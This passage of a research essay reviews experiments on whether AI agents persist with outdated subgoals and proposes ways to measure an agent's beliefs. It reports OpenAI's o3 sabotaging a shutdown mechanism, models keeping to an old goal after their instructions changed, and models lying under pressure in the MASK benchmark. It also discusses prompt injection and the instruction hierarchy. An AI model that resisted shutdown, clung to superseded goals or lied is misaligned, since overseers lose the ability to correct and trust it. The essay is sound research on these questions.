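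Asking the question could also change what the agent did next. In one run, GPT-4o stated its goal, then reviewed its portfolio and recommended selling two high-emission stocks it had kept until then. This is a good reason to question a forked copy of the run, which leaves the original undisturbed.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word), most models drifted much less, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. The researchers suspect that agents continue the pattern of their own transcripts, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

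A further test erased the transcript at the end of the first phase, leaving only the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the first phase, as we would expect if the agent had been continuing a pattern. However, erasing the transcript would also remove a stale belief or a taste for profit acquired during that phase, so the test can't distinguish between these three explanations.

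### Agents that know the phase has ended

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulation. They swapped the goals, so the agent had to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, then maximise profit. Unlike GPT-4o mini, the newer models consistently recognised when the first phase had ended. Most of them drifted little after a first phase of 32 steps, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably even though they had identified the right goal.

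Three of the published transcripts show why a drift score is hard to interpret.

- GPT-4o mini, shortly after the first phase had ended, was still planning to avoid high emitters so as to maintain the emissions target. It gave no sign of knowing that the phase was over.
- Qwen3-235B, continuing a run that GPT-4o mini had started, reported that emissions were 97.1 million tonnes and therefore below the target. It then proposed to keep reducing them.
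- Qwen3-235B, in a run of its own, wrote that profit was now its only objective and that the environment was not its responsibility. It called two of its low-emission stocks prime candidates for sale, but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

In the last run, premise 3 very clearly holds, yet the agent kept the stocks. It seems to have been unsure whether it was allowed to sell, although the system prompt told it to move old investments into better ones, so it would be odd to conclude that it valued low emissions for their own sake.

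Menon and colleagues tested how much that instruction mattered by removing it from some runs in which a new model took over from a drifting one. GPT-5-mini followed the assigned goal consistently with the instruction and imperfectly without it. The instruction made little difference for most other models.

In such takeovers, one model can also inherit another's drift. GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and ten more steps, then a newer model continued from its transcript for another ten. After a first phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the stocks already held. The newer models had not spent those 32 steps minimising emissions themselves, so they can't have come to value low emissions by pursuing them, unless reading about the pursuit has the same effect.

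In a separate experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to give the agent the opposite goal, without telling it about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The researchers suggest that these models either did not notice the change or chose to ignore it, and the results are consistent with both explanations. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before it acts usually switched. In one run it wrote that it had been doing the complete opposite of its mandate, so for that model at least, the main difficulty seems to have been noticing the change.

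They also built a hospital simulation in which the agent must order the emergency queue by medical need until 5 p.m. and by insurance status after that. The agent sees the time at every step, and all the models recognised the switch, but several still left some uninsured patients ahead of insured ones. Intrinsic value plausibly explains this, since a model may well have learned in training to care about treating the sickest people first. But treating them first remained just as good for the patients after 5 p.m., so the simulation tested a conflict between an instruction and a possible value more than whether a means had become an end.

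### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. An agent's resistance to being switched off does not necessarily mean that it values its own survival.

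However, staying on was still useful to the model, because it could not finish the problems or submit its answers once the machine was off. Premise 1 from the credits example was therefore false here. The model's instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown also conflicted, and nothing specified which took priority.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a run failed if the model first tried to save its answers or tried to disable the shutdown script.

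| What the team told the model | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs of each. When Gemini failed to comply in the second version, its reasoning always mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. In most of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

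The last version is the closest to a persistence test. Once the model had submitted its answers, staying on no longer helped with the task, and the model let the machine shut down. This limits how much it could have valued staying on, but doesn't rule out that it valued it somewhat, because the model was also obeying an order. An agent with a mild wish to keep running and a stronger wish to follow instructions would have done the same.

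In its own follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions did not completely remove the resistance. The Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than the team's own. The team concluded that the models' behaviour was too sensitive to wording for the experiment to reveal a mild preference for survival, if there was one.

A critic objected that the team's explanation didn't make the behaviour any less worrying. A model that resists shutdown to finish its task is behaving as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. If a clear order stops it, the order has outweighed this reasoning but hasn't removed it, and nobody can forbid in advance every harmful means a model might use.

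A member of the team replied that resisting shutdown for the sake of one task differs from having a general drive to survive, and that the results could be explained without such a drive. The critic thought the distinction mattered little for the danger, since a model could conclude in each new task that staying on would help. The team member disagreed, arguing that if a model's goals come from its prompt, people can also put constraints in the prompt, but that these may not restrain a drive the model brings to every task.

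They disagree about how dangerous instrumental reasoning is, and the critic did not claim that the models valued survival for its own sake. The lesson for designers of persistence tests is to check that the subgoal no longer serves any of the agent's instructions, and to state which instruction takes priority if two conflict.

### Sunk costs

People often stay with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. An agent that did the same might keep pursuing a subgoal it knew was useless and had never valued for its own sake.

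Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this tendency with a classic investment exercise. The model puts $10 million into one of a company's two divisions, receives that division's results for the next five years, and then divides another $20 million between the two. People are most likely to put more money into a failing division if they chose it themselves. After bad results, o4-mini gave the division an average of $4.65 million when the model had made the original choice and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. After good results, it gave more than $14 million in both cases.

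When two agents discussed the investment as equals, they committed more money to the failing course in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one only advised the other. The researchers also asked the model to play a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and had a divorce and a child's college fees to worry about. In this role, the model gave the division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget.

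This last figure is weak evidence about sunk costs, because an executive whose stock options depend on the division has a selfish reason to fund it, and a model that plays the part well will do so. We can't tell from the share of the budget whether the model funded the division because of past investment, the character's finances or hope that the division would recover.

Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, a larger relative of the model in the grid experiments, when the prompt plainly stated a project's poor prospects. In people, past investment raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro in which the effect was weak or negligible in all eight models tested. Stating the prospects plainly is also good practice in a persistence test because the agent doesn't have to work them out,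 though it still has to believe them.

These results are hard to interpret because the sunk-cost fallacy is famous. A model was probably trained on many explanations of why it is a mistake, and may recognise the test and give the approved answer. Bose therefore varied whether the prompt named the effect or presented the task as routine work, and whether it used the textbook scenario or an invented one with the same structure.

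Naming the effect made a large difference in another of the study's experiments, based on Asch's work on conformity. Several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about line lengths, and then gpt-oss-120B answered. It never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt presented it as a replication of Asch's experiment. When it conformed, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead.

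The sunk-cost effect, by contrast, never appeared, which makes it less likely that the label or a memorised scenario was suppressing it. But an invented project with money already spent on it is still recognisable as a sunk-cost problem, and Bose did not test whether a model can identify an experiment from its structure alone. A model reading about past spending also lacks what an agent has after collecting credits for thirty steps, which is a long record of its own choices in its context. Such records had a strong influence in the trading simulation.

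The grid and trading experiments show that language-model agents do pursue subgoals that no longer help them. Only the trading experiments recorded much about what the agents believed at the time, largely because the system prompt told the agents to reason out loud. When those records show a reason, it is usually an overlooked change, a misread instruction or pressure from other people's messages. None of the runs described here requires assuming that the agent had come to value the subgoal for itself.

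## Whether the agent notices and trusts the message

Agents in the trading simulation often missed a change that nobody had announced. A persistence test announces the change, but the agent may still miss the message, or may read it and not believe it.

### Noticing and acting

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how much a message's placement matters. Agents had to check a server and report its disk use, memory, load and busiest processes. After an agent's first or second command, a notice told it to stop, issue no further commands and explain why. The same text appeared at the end of the command's output in some runs and as a separate message in the conversation in others.

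| Model | Where the notice appeared | Runs that mentioned it | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation message | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tool output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

With the two OpenAI models, which were old by 2026, the channel determined whether the agent mentioned the notice in its final report, but not whether it stopped. These agents went on to run about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job, and those that had seen the notice tended to mention it only at the end. Gemini usually noticed the text, even in tool output, and usually stopped, although in three runs it mentioned the notice and continued.

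Experiments therefore need to measure noticing and acting separately. An experimenter who recorded only whether GPT-4o stopped would have concluded that the channel made no difference, while recording only the mentions would have suggested that a conversation message solved the problem.

Mentions are an imperfect measure of noticing, since an agent can read a notice and leave it out of a report about disk space. They are also easy to miscount. Munirathinam's first list of keywords included "recuse", which was part of the test account's name, so the scorer counted a mention in a run where the agent never received the notice. Similarly, an agent that collects credits writes about them all the time, so a search for "credits" would not show whether it had noticed the update.

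The notice was also an order, whereas an update message states a fact. An agent may ignore an order because it thinks its task matters more, but ignoring the fact that credits are useless slows down that task. The OpenAI models might therefore have responded better to an update than they did to the notice.

### Beliefs that survive the evidence

An agent can also see the relevant fact and still reason as if it were false. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, call this belief inertia. They studied it in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where an agent might see a knife on a counter and then decide it still had to find one.

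To measure a belief, they added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key was in the box. They then read the scores (logits) that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. The measured belief is

B = [L(yes | history) − L(no | history)] − [L(yes | no history) − L(no | no history)],

where L is the score. The second bracket removes any general leaning towards one answer to that question. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign when the true answer was no, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief.

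One study collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation, and measured the agent's belief at three moments. Before the agent's previous action, the measured belief was close to zero. After the action, but before the agent saw the result, it was strongly wrong, so the agent had apparently assumed an outcome. When the agent read the result, the belief moved slightly towards the truth but stayed wrong.

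When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which left the crucial observation plainly visible, 95 percent of the cases still showed belief inertia, so a long history was not the cause. In a separate check on 100 cases, they compared the measurement with what agents wrote next. It matched 96 percent of the thoughts that implied "no" and 92 percent of those that implied "yes".

These figures do not show how common belief inertia is, because the researchers chose cases in which the agents had neglected an observation. This selection also made a wrong belief likely. The study's trained agents had only 1.7 or 3 billion parameters, and larger models may update their beliefs more readily.

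The researchers tried to correct the belief by adding a description of the household's true state to the agent's history. Afterwards, the measured belief was correct and the agent completed more tasks. The observation had already contained the crucial fact, so these agents seem to have needed it stated more plainly, although the description may also have given them other useful information.

An experimenter could try the same in the credits example by adding a short status summary before each choice, saying that jobs run at full speed and credits save no time. If the agent then stops collecting, a stale belief probably explains why it had continued. But a summary that repeatedly mentions credits might also look like a hint to stop, so it should include several other facts about the task.

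### When users change their minds

People who use agents often change a request halfway through. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. About 60 percent of the way through each task, the user added to the request, corrected it or withdrew part of it. The researchers estimated that point from the length of a run without interruptions.

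After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the tasks. Most models completed almost none when they never received the correction, so Opus clearly used many of these messages. Withdrawals are closer to a test of persistence, because they make work on the withdrawn part pointless. But they improved success less, since agents did comparatively well without them. An agent can therefore score well even if it kept working on something the user no longer wanted.

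Zou and colleagues describe an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the old route. They note that an agent may acknowledge such a change and still make this mistake.

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) examines why a change may not reach every step it affects. Suppose an agent has filtered hotels by location and then by rating, and the user now wants to be near the airport. The list of highly rated hotels is useless, even though the rating requirement hasn't changed. A model can't detect this by checking only the rating step.

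In one experiment on 188 artificial plans, Chowdhury had GPT-4o judge each earlier result separately to decide whether an agent could still use it. GPT-4o reused 30 outdated results and achieved 28 percent of the possible savings. It reused no outdated results and achieved all of the savings when it only had to classify the user's change and ordinary code worked out the consequences.

The wording of an update message matters for the same reason. If the message says only that jobs now run at full speed, the agent has to work out that credits are useless, and may have to do so again each time it could collect one. The message in the credits example says outright that credits have no effect.

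Keeping old history can also hurt performance after a change. In 120 runs with GPT-5, agents that kept their full message history after a change completed 11 percent of tasks, while agents that instead received a summary of what was done and what remained completed 52 percent. Replacing the history with a summary may be good engineering, but in a persistence test it would remove the record of collecting credits and any habit that depends on it, much as erasing the transcript did in the trading simulation.

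### Reasons to doubt the message

An agent that reads the message may have good reason not to believe it. The message contradicts thirty steps of experience, and it may also resemble an attack. Web pages and files can contain text written to hijack an agent that reads them, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source and to be wary of tool results that try to redirect them. Munirathinam cites a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues that formalises this ranking as an instruction hierarchy. A model trained this way should distrust a line in a job's output that tells it to give up a useful activity.

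This training mainly concerns instructions, and an agent could do very little if it rejected facts from its tools. The update should therefore be a statement that credits have no effect, rather than an order to stop collecting them. The agent might rightly ignore an order from a tool, and it might obey one from the user without believing anything new about credits.

There is direct evidence that models doubt corrections. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed a detail of a maths or programming problem, then inserted a correction partway through a model's reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the correction came late. In one example, the correction raised the lower end of a range of scores from 0 to 1. The model repeated the correction, objected that the range had started at 0 in the original problem, and went back and forth between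 the two versions. The researchers had told it in the system prompt to expect updates.

Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt and say it caused about 80 percent of the errors that followed a correction made 30 percent of the way through. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the grid experiments, showed much less of it than the others. The researchers then added a few sentences in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of maths problems but only reduced it on harder maths and programming.

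The added text contained both a sentence about the source and a reminder to revise the reasoning. The models may have doubted the source until the text vouched for it, or they may have believed the correction but failed to use it until reminded. An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing the sentence and the reminder in different runs.

### Which sources models accept

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured trust more directly in four recent models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, changing only the claim's source. Models followed the claim far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than from the user, and somewhat more often from the user than from a neutral third party. The results of a lookup tool were among the most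 persuasive sources, and most models followed the claim nearly as often when the user said the tool had given that answer.

Trust also varied widely between models. In a further test, half of the claims were correct and contradicted a wrong answer from the model. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98 percent of the answers from a source described as reliable, and Claude Opus 5 adopted 27 percent. If these models treated update messages the same way, Opus would keep collecting credits far more often than Sonnet, even if neither valued credits. The rates may well differ for credits, though, because the quiz claims conflict with what the model learned in training, while the update message conflicts with what happened earlier in the task.

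Attempts to make models less deferential can have a similar effect. When Shapira and colleagues used system prompts that warned models against deferring to the user, the models also accepted fewer claims from reliable sources. When they zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, those models also accepted fewer corrections from other sources, including correct ones. A new version of a model might therefore persist more than the old one simply because its developer trained it not to flatter people.

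Tool results were very persuasive in the quiz, whereas GPT-4o never mentioned a notice to halt in tool output. The quiz used much newer models, but the tool's role also differed. In the quiz, the tool returned an answer that the model had asked for, while the notice came at the end of output that the agent was reading for something else. An agent may therefore be more likely to accept an update in a status report it has requested, under a heading such as "time saved per credit", than one that follows the log of a finished job.

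Shapira and colleagues also told models how often a source had been right, and models followed the source more often as that rate rose. An experimenter could likewise tell agents how often the scheduler's notices had been right. In the credits example, an agent that wants only to finish the jobs and believes the stated rate should stop once the rate passes 80 percent. If agents persist less as the rate rises, doubt about the source explains part of their persistence. If they persist as often at 99 percent as at 50, either they ignore the rate or something other than doubt makes them persist.

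Two other studies offer methods for this kind of test. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compares sources such as newspapers, governments and social media, using conflicting facts that are equally plausible so that only the source's credibility differs, and controls for the order in which the facts appear. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how far one source moves a model's estimate away from the average of the other sources, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means full acceptance. In the credits example, each credit saves five steps in the agent's experience, but none according to the message. An agent that makes a new schedule in which each credit saves four steps has moved a fifth of the way, so it scores 0.2.

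### Controls for the credits example

The simplest control is to send the same message through different channels, such as a job's output, a status report or the conversation, and from different senders, such as the scheduler, the user or another agent. How much an agent values a credit should not depend on who reported that credits had stopped working. If agents stop when the user reports this but continue when the scheduler does, intrinsic value cannot fully explain why they continue. However, an agent may treat any remark from the user as a request and stop out of obedience.

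To check whether the agent noticed the message, the experimenter can fork the run just before the agent's next choice and ask the copy what has changed since the task began. This is better than asking what the message said about credits, which would direct the copy to a line it may have overlooked. A wrong answer is good evidence that the agent missed the update, but a right answer is weaker evidence that it noticed, because even a general question prompts the copy to reread its history. A right answer also doesn't show that the agent believes the message, which has to be tested with different questions.

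The experimenter also needs an irrelevant message of the same length, such as a notice that the scheduler now records times in a different time zone, because any interruption might make an agent reconsider its plan. Suppose 90 percent of agents collect the next credit when they receive no message, 80 percent after the irrelevant message and 30 percent after the update. The update lowers the rate by 60 points, but 10 of those come from the interruption and 50 from the update's content.

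### Letting the agent check for itself

An agent that doubts the message could time a job with a credit and an identical job without one. This test will confirm the message only if credits have really stopped saving time. Falsely claiming that they have would keep the task the same for agents that did not receive the message, but an agent that ran the test would find the claim false and be right to go on collecting credits. If the change is real, the agent can check it rather than rely on the sender's word, although it may still suspect that the whole task is staged.

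The opportunity to check creates another problem, because the obvious way to test credits is to collect one. Suppose the agent does not value credits for their own sake, has ten more chances to collect one, can see immediately whether a credit saves time, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that credits still work. The first credit takes one step to collect and saves half a step on average, an expected loss of 0.5 steps. But if it works, the agent can collect nine more, each saving four steps net. A 10 percent chance of saving those 36 steps is an expected gain of 3.6 steps, so collecting the first credit is clearly worthwhile.

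With n chances left, the agent should test a credit whenever p exceeds 1/(4n + 1). For ten chances this is about 2.4 percent, so even an agent that is 97 percent sure the message is true has reason to collect one more. Collecting a single credit after the update is therefore very weak evidence that the agent values credits intrinsically. Continuing to collect them after several have plainly saved no time is much stronger evidence, though the ALFWorld agents show that an agent can keep a false belief even after an observation that plainly contradicts it.

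Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, give some reasons not to let the agent decide whether to check. They tested GPT-4o mini in simulated environments that changed during a task, where checking a fact used up a step. In an environment with tools that depended on one another, 43.1 percent of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end when checks targeted facts that mattered to the task, compared with 31.3 percent when checks came at regular intervals. When the targeted method ignored the agent's stated uncertainty, the share of correct beliefs rose to 48.8 percent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5 percent to 8.2 percent.

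Song and Cai also point out that an agent will never correct a false belief it holds with confidence if it checks only the beliefs it is unsure about. After thirty steps in which credits always saved time, the agent is likely to be confident in a stale belief about them.

It is better to give every agent the same evidence. Just after the update, the software could run two identical jobs, one with a free credit and one without, and show the agent how long each took. No agent would then need to use a step on a credit to get that evidence.

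Making a real change gives the experimenter less control. Once agents have seen the two times, their choices no longer show the effect of the message alone. The change also leaves more time before the deadline, which might make agents less careful about wasting a step. Agents in every group should therefore experience the same change at the same step, and the groups should differ only in what they are told and shown.

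The experimenter needs three groups of agents: one that only reads the message, one that only sees the timed jobs, and one that gets both. If agents that only see the jobs stop as readily as those that get both, the message added little to what they could learn from the jobs.

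## Asking the agent what it believes

The most direct way to find out whether an agent believes an update message is to ask it. Researchers call this elicitation, and they use plain questions, forced choices or bets. The answers need careful interpretation because asking can change the agent's belief, and an agent that still has the message in its context can answer correctly just by repeating it.

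### Questioning a forked copy

In the credits example, the experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. Pause the run after the update message, just before the agent decides whether to collect the next credit, and copy everything in its context.
2. Ask the copy how likely it is, from 0 to 100 percent, that collecting a credit now would shorten the next job. Then discard the copy.
3. Repeat this with new copies, using several wordings and several samples of each.
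4. Resume the original run and record whether the agent collects the credit.
5. Compare the copies' answers with the break-even credence, which is 20 percent in this example.

If the answers average 35 percent, intrinsic value isn't needed to explain why the agent continues. If they average 4 percent, the expected saving is 0.2 steps and something else must account for the other 0.8. That might be intrinsic value, but it could also be a habit, an instruction or a wish to test the message. The spread of the answers also matters, because if half the copies say 0 percent and half say 70, the average of 35 describes none of them.

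The question goes to a copy of the agent because asking can change what an agent does next, as may have happened with GPT-4o in the trading simulation. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) cite studies of this effect in people, and avoid it in language models by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. For the credits agent, a forked copy is better than a separate conversation because it keeps the thirty steps of experience that might make the agent doubt the message.

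Forking protects the original run, but the copy still has to think about credits to reply, and it may work out something the original never considered. For this reason, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, excluded their model's answers from their main measure of belief. They ran GPT-OSS-20B in the kind of grid that Arghal and colleagues used, and separately asked it about its surroundings. In three cases where the agent tried to walk into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. So if a copy calls credits useless, the agent had the information but may not have been using it. If the copy says credits still help, that is stronger evidence of a stale belief or of doubt, because the question gave it a reason to reconsider.

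Okcu and colleagues' results also show why one answer per question isn't enough. They asked the model whether the key was next to the agent in a given direction, using 33 grid positions from a set of failures. The model was right 67.4 percent of the time when it always gave its most likely answer, while the most common of ten sampled answers was right 97 percent of the time.

The prompt's wording can also affect how consistent a model's answers are. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures how much a bettor could gain from inconsistencies in the probabilities that models give for an asset's next-day return. The gain fell when the prompt added statistics about returns it already listed, and rose when it added a headline.

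For strong models, though, a stated probability is a fairly good measure of belief. Smolin and Wilder compared stated probabilities with the degree of belief they had inferred from many kinds of answers, and found that the two agreed well in highly capable models. A weaker model's stated probabilities may rise and fall with its belief without matching it, so its "30 percent" can't be compared with a threshold of 20 percent. An experimenter could check for this by giving the same model a credit that works one time in five and seeing what probability it reports.

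The question also has to come at the right time. By the end of the task, the agent has seen that jobs finish no sooner with credits, so its answer may reflect what it learned after the choice that the experimenter wants to explain. Timing also matters within a single decision. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move, and its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. It is therefore worth forking the run both before the agent starts to reason and after it has finished reasoning but not yet acted. If copies from before the reasoning answer 40 percent and copies from after it answer 5 percent, the agent probably worked out in between that credits were useless. It may still have decided to collect one before working that out, and copies from the middle of the reasoning could show whether it did.

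### Removing the pressure to say otherwise

An agent may also say something it does not believe. For example, if its instructions praise collecting credits, it may defend doing so when asked, even if it believes that collecting them no longer helps. Neutral elicitation means asking again without pressure to give a particular answer. This approach defines the agent's belief as the answer it gives under those conditions.

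Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define belief more exactly, which they needed to do to train probes that detect statements a model believes are false. They start from a context with some pressure that, given the model's training, should make it deny a claim. They then make the smallest change that removes the pressure. If the model now affirms the claim with high probability, and no other incentive has replaced the old one, they count it as believing the claim.

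They also accept other grounds for attributing a belief, including clear evidence in the context, such as a tool result that contains the claim. By that standard, the credits agent believes the update message as soon as it arrives. The rule is convenient for labelling 163,016 transcripts, but using it in a persistence test would mean assuming premise 3 without checking it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of neutral elicitation. It tests honesty with 1,500 examples, each containing a factual claim and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, for instance in a grant proposal or a press statement. In most examples, the researchers also ask the model about the claim three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the claim is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.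 Otherwise, they count a lie whenever the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers. Another language model judges the responses, and its judgments matched human labels in 86.4 percent of 150 examples.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 percent, and no model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46 percent. In the remaining examples, a model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but tended to lie more. In a follow-up, the researchers tried to remove the pressure on GPT-4o and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's results in 83.6 percent of cases, which suggests that the neutral questions had mostly elicited what the model believed.

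Some later models score much higher. By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning had scored 95 percent on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had scored 72 percent. The top score on a later version of the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, is 96 percent. These scores are the share of responses that are not lies, so they include evasions and cases where no belief was found, which together make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's results, reports that most of seven newer models still fit the old trend of larger models lying more, but two were much more honest than the trend predicts. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a recent model will report its beliefs honestly under pressure.

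Neutral elicitation works in MASK because, in most cases, the model learned the facts in training and the pressure comes from the prompt. Ren and colleagues exclude prompts containing claims of new evidence, because these might change the model's mind, and a changed answer would then not be a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues are less strict in one of their tests. They took exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then showed it an answer key with a different answer. They counted the model as deceptive if it switched, although a reasonable reader might well believe an answer key.

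An update message is meant to change the agent's mind, so it is what MASK leaves out. The message provides evidence that credits are useless, but it also pressures the agent to say so. The experimenter can remove other pressures, such as praise for credits in the instructions, but cannot remove the message without removing the reason for the belief. About a quarter of MASK's examples supply the facts in the prompt, and those examples have no belief questions.

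### Telling belief from repetition

Suppose the copies say that a credit has a 3 percent chance of helping. They may believe the update, or they may have just converted the words "credits have no effect" in their context into a number. To tell which, the experimenter can send other agents different messages and ask questions that the messages do not answer.

One useful control is a message from the same sender as the real update, in similar words, saying that credits now save ten steps, twice as many as before. An agent that believes this and an agent that only repeats it will give the same answers, so the experimenter also has to look at what they do. These agents were already collecting every credit, so the experimenter should raise the number of steps needed to collect one to nine. A credit is then worth collecting only if the agent is more than 80 percent sure that the message is true,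 the same confidence it needs to stop collecting after the real update.

If the copies agree with whichever message they received, but the agents won't spend nine steps to collect credits after the good news and still collect them when it takes one step after the bad news, the copies' answers are probably just repetition. If the agents do spend nine steps after the good news but still collect credits after the bad, they can evidently use such messages. They may value credits, collect them from habit, or be quicker to believe good news than bad.

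Another control is to send an implausible message. Suppose a job took 12 steps without a credit and 7 with one, and the message says that each credit now saves 500 steps. Copies that report near certainty that this is true are either repeating the message or extremely gullible, so the experimenter learns little from their agreement with the real update.

The questions should not point the copy to the message. The experimenter can ask how long the next job will take with a credit and how long without one, among other questions about the deadline and the queue, rather than asking whether credits still work. According to the message, all jobs now run at full speed, so a copy that believes it should answer 7 steps to both. The copy can't take that number from the message, which doesn't contain it, and a copy that has only picked up the phrase about credits may still answer 7 steps with a credit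 and 12 without.

The table gives invented answers for three agents.

| What the copies report | Believes the update | Doubts the sender | Echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a credit still helps, after the real update | 3% | 40% | 3% |
| Chance that a credit saves 10 steps, after the matched message | 97% | 60% | 97% |
| Chance that a credit saves 500 steps, after the implausible message | 1% | 1% | 97% |
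| Length of the next job with and without a credit, after the real update | 7 and 7 steps | 7 and 9 steps | 7 and 12 steps |

An agent shows it is echoing when it agrees with every message, however absurd, but keeps the same job estimates after the real update. The doubter gives 12 steps a 40 percent chance and 7 steps a 60 percent chance, which averages to its estimate of 9 steps.

### Bets and scoring rules

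Economists who ask people for probabilities often pay them according to a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they think. A common rule pays 1 − (r − x)², where r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a copy's credence that credits still help is 0.3. If it reports 0.3, it receives 0.51 if they do help and 0.91 if they don't, for an average of 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. If it repeats the message and reports 0, it receives nothing if credits help and 1 if they don't, for an average of 0.70. In general, a report that is off by d lowers the average by d², so an honest report earns the highest average. The squaring is essential because a rule that subtracted the plain distance between r and x would give an average of 0.58 for the honest report and 0.70 for reporting 0.

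All this assumes that the copy cares only about the score. If it also expects approval worth 0.1 for agreeing with the update, reporting 0 brings 0.80 and beats the honest answer. The agent might care more about a reward of extra time for its jobs, but if each step of that time matters three times as much to it when credits still work, an agent with a credence of 0.3 that they do does best to report 0.56. The copy must also believe that the reward is real. The experimenter could make it real by letting the copy use the time it has won to finish its jobs.

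Yamin and colleagues think it is hard to justify any particular assumption about what a language model wants, or to offer it a credible reward in a simulation. They therefore use two conditions to test the model's reports without assuming particular preferences.

- Once an observer knows the probability that the model reported, its decision should give no further clue to the truth. If it does, the model knew something it did not report.
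- As the reported probability of a claim rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the claim is true.

Both conditions are necessary, because a model that reported and acted at random would meet the first. On diagnostic tasks in four medical settings, models' decisions contained information missing from their reports, although the strongest models' reports left out little.

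To apply this to credits, the experimenter would need the update to be true in some runs and false in others, with some clue to which was which. If, among agents whose copies all report 10 percent, the ones that collect credits are mostly in runs where credits still work, those agents picked up on a clue that is not reflected in the reports. However, the method would not show whether an agent values credits intrinsically, because an agent that wants credits for their own sake can meet both conditions if it collects fewer of them as it becomes surer that they are useless.

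Bets are another way to ask for the same number. Smolin and Wilder gave models equivalent decisions in three forms. A model might be told to act if a probability exceeded 33 percent, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accept or refuse a bet at 2 to 1. For the most capable models, a method fitted only to the answers in two forms accurately predicted the answers in the third. So with a strong model, a hypothetical bet mainly checks whether its answers are consistent. It gives the model no new reason to be honest, because the stakes exist only in the prompt.

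### What the agent writes before it acts

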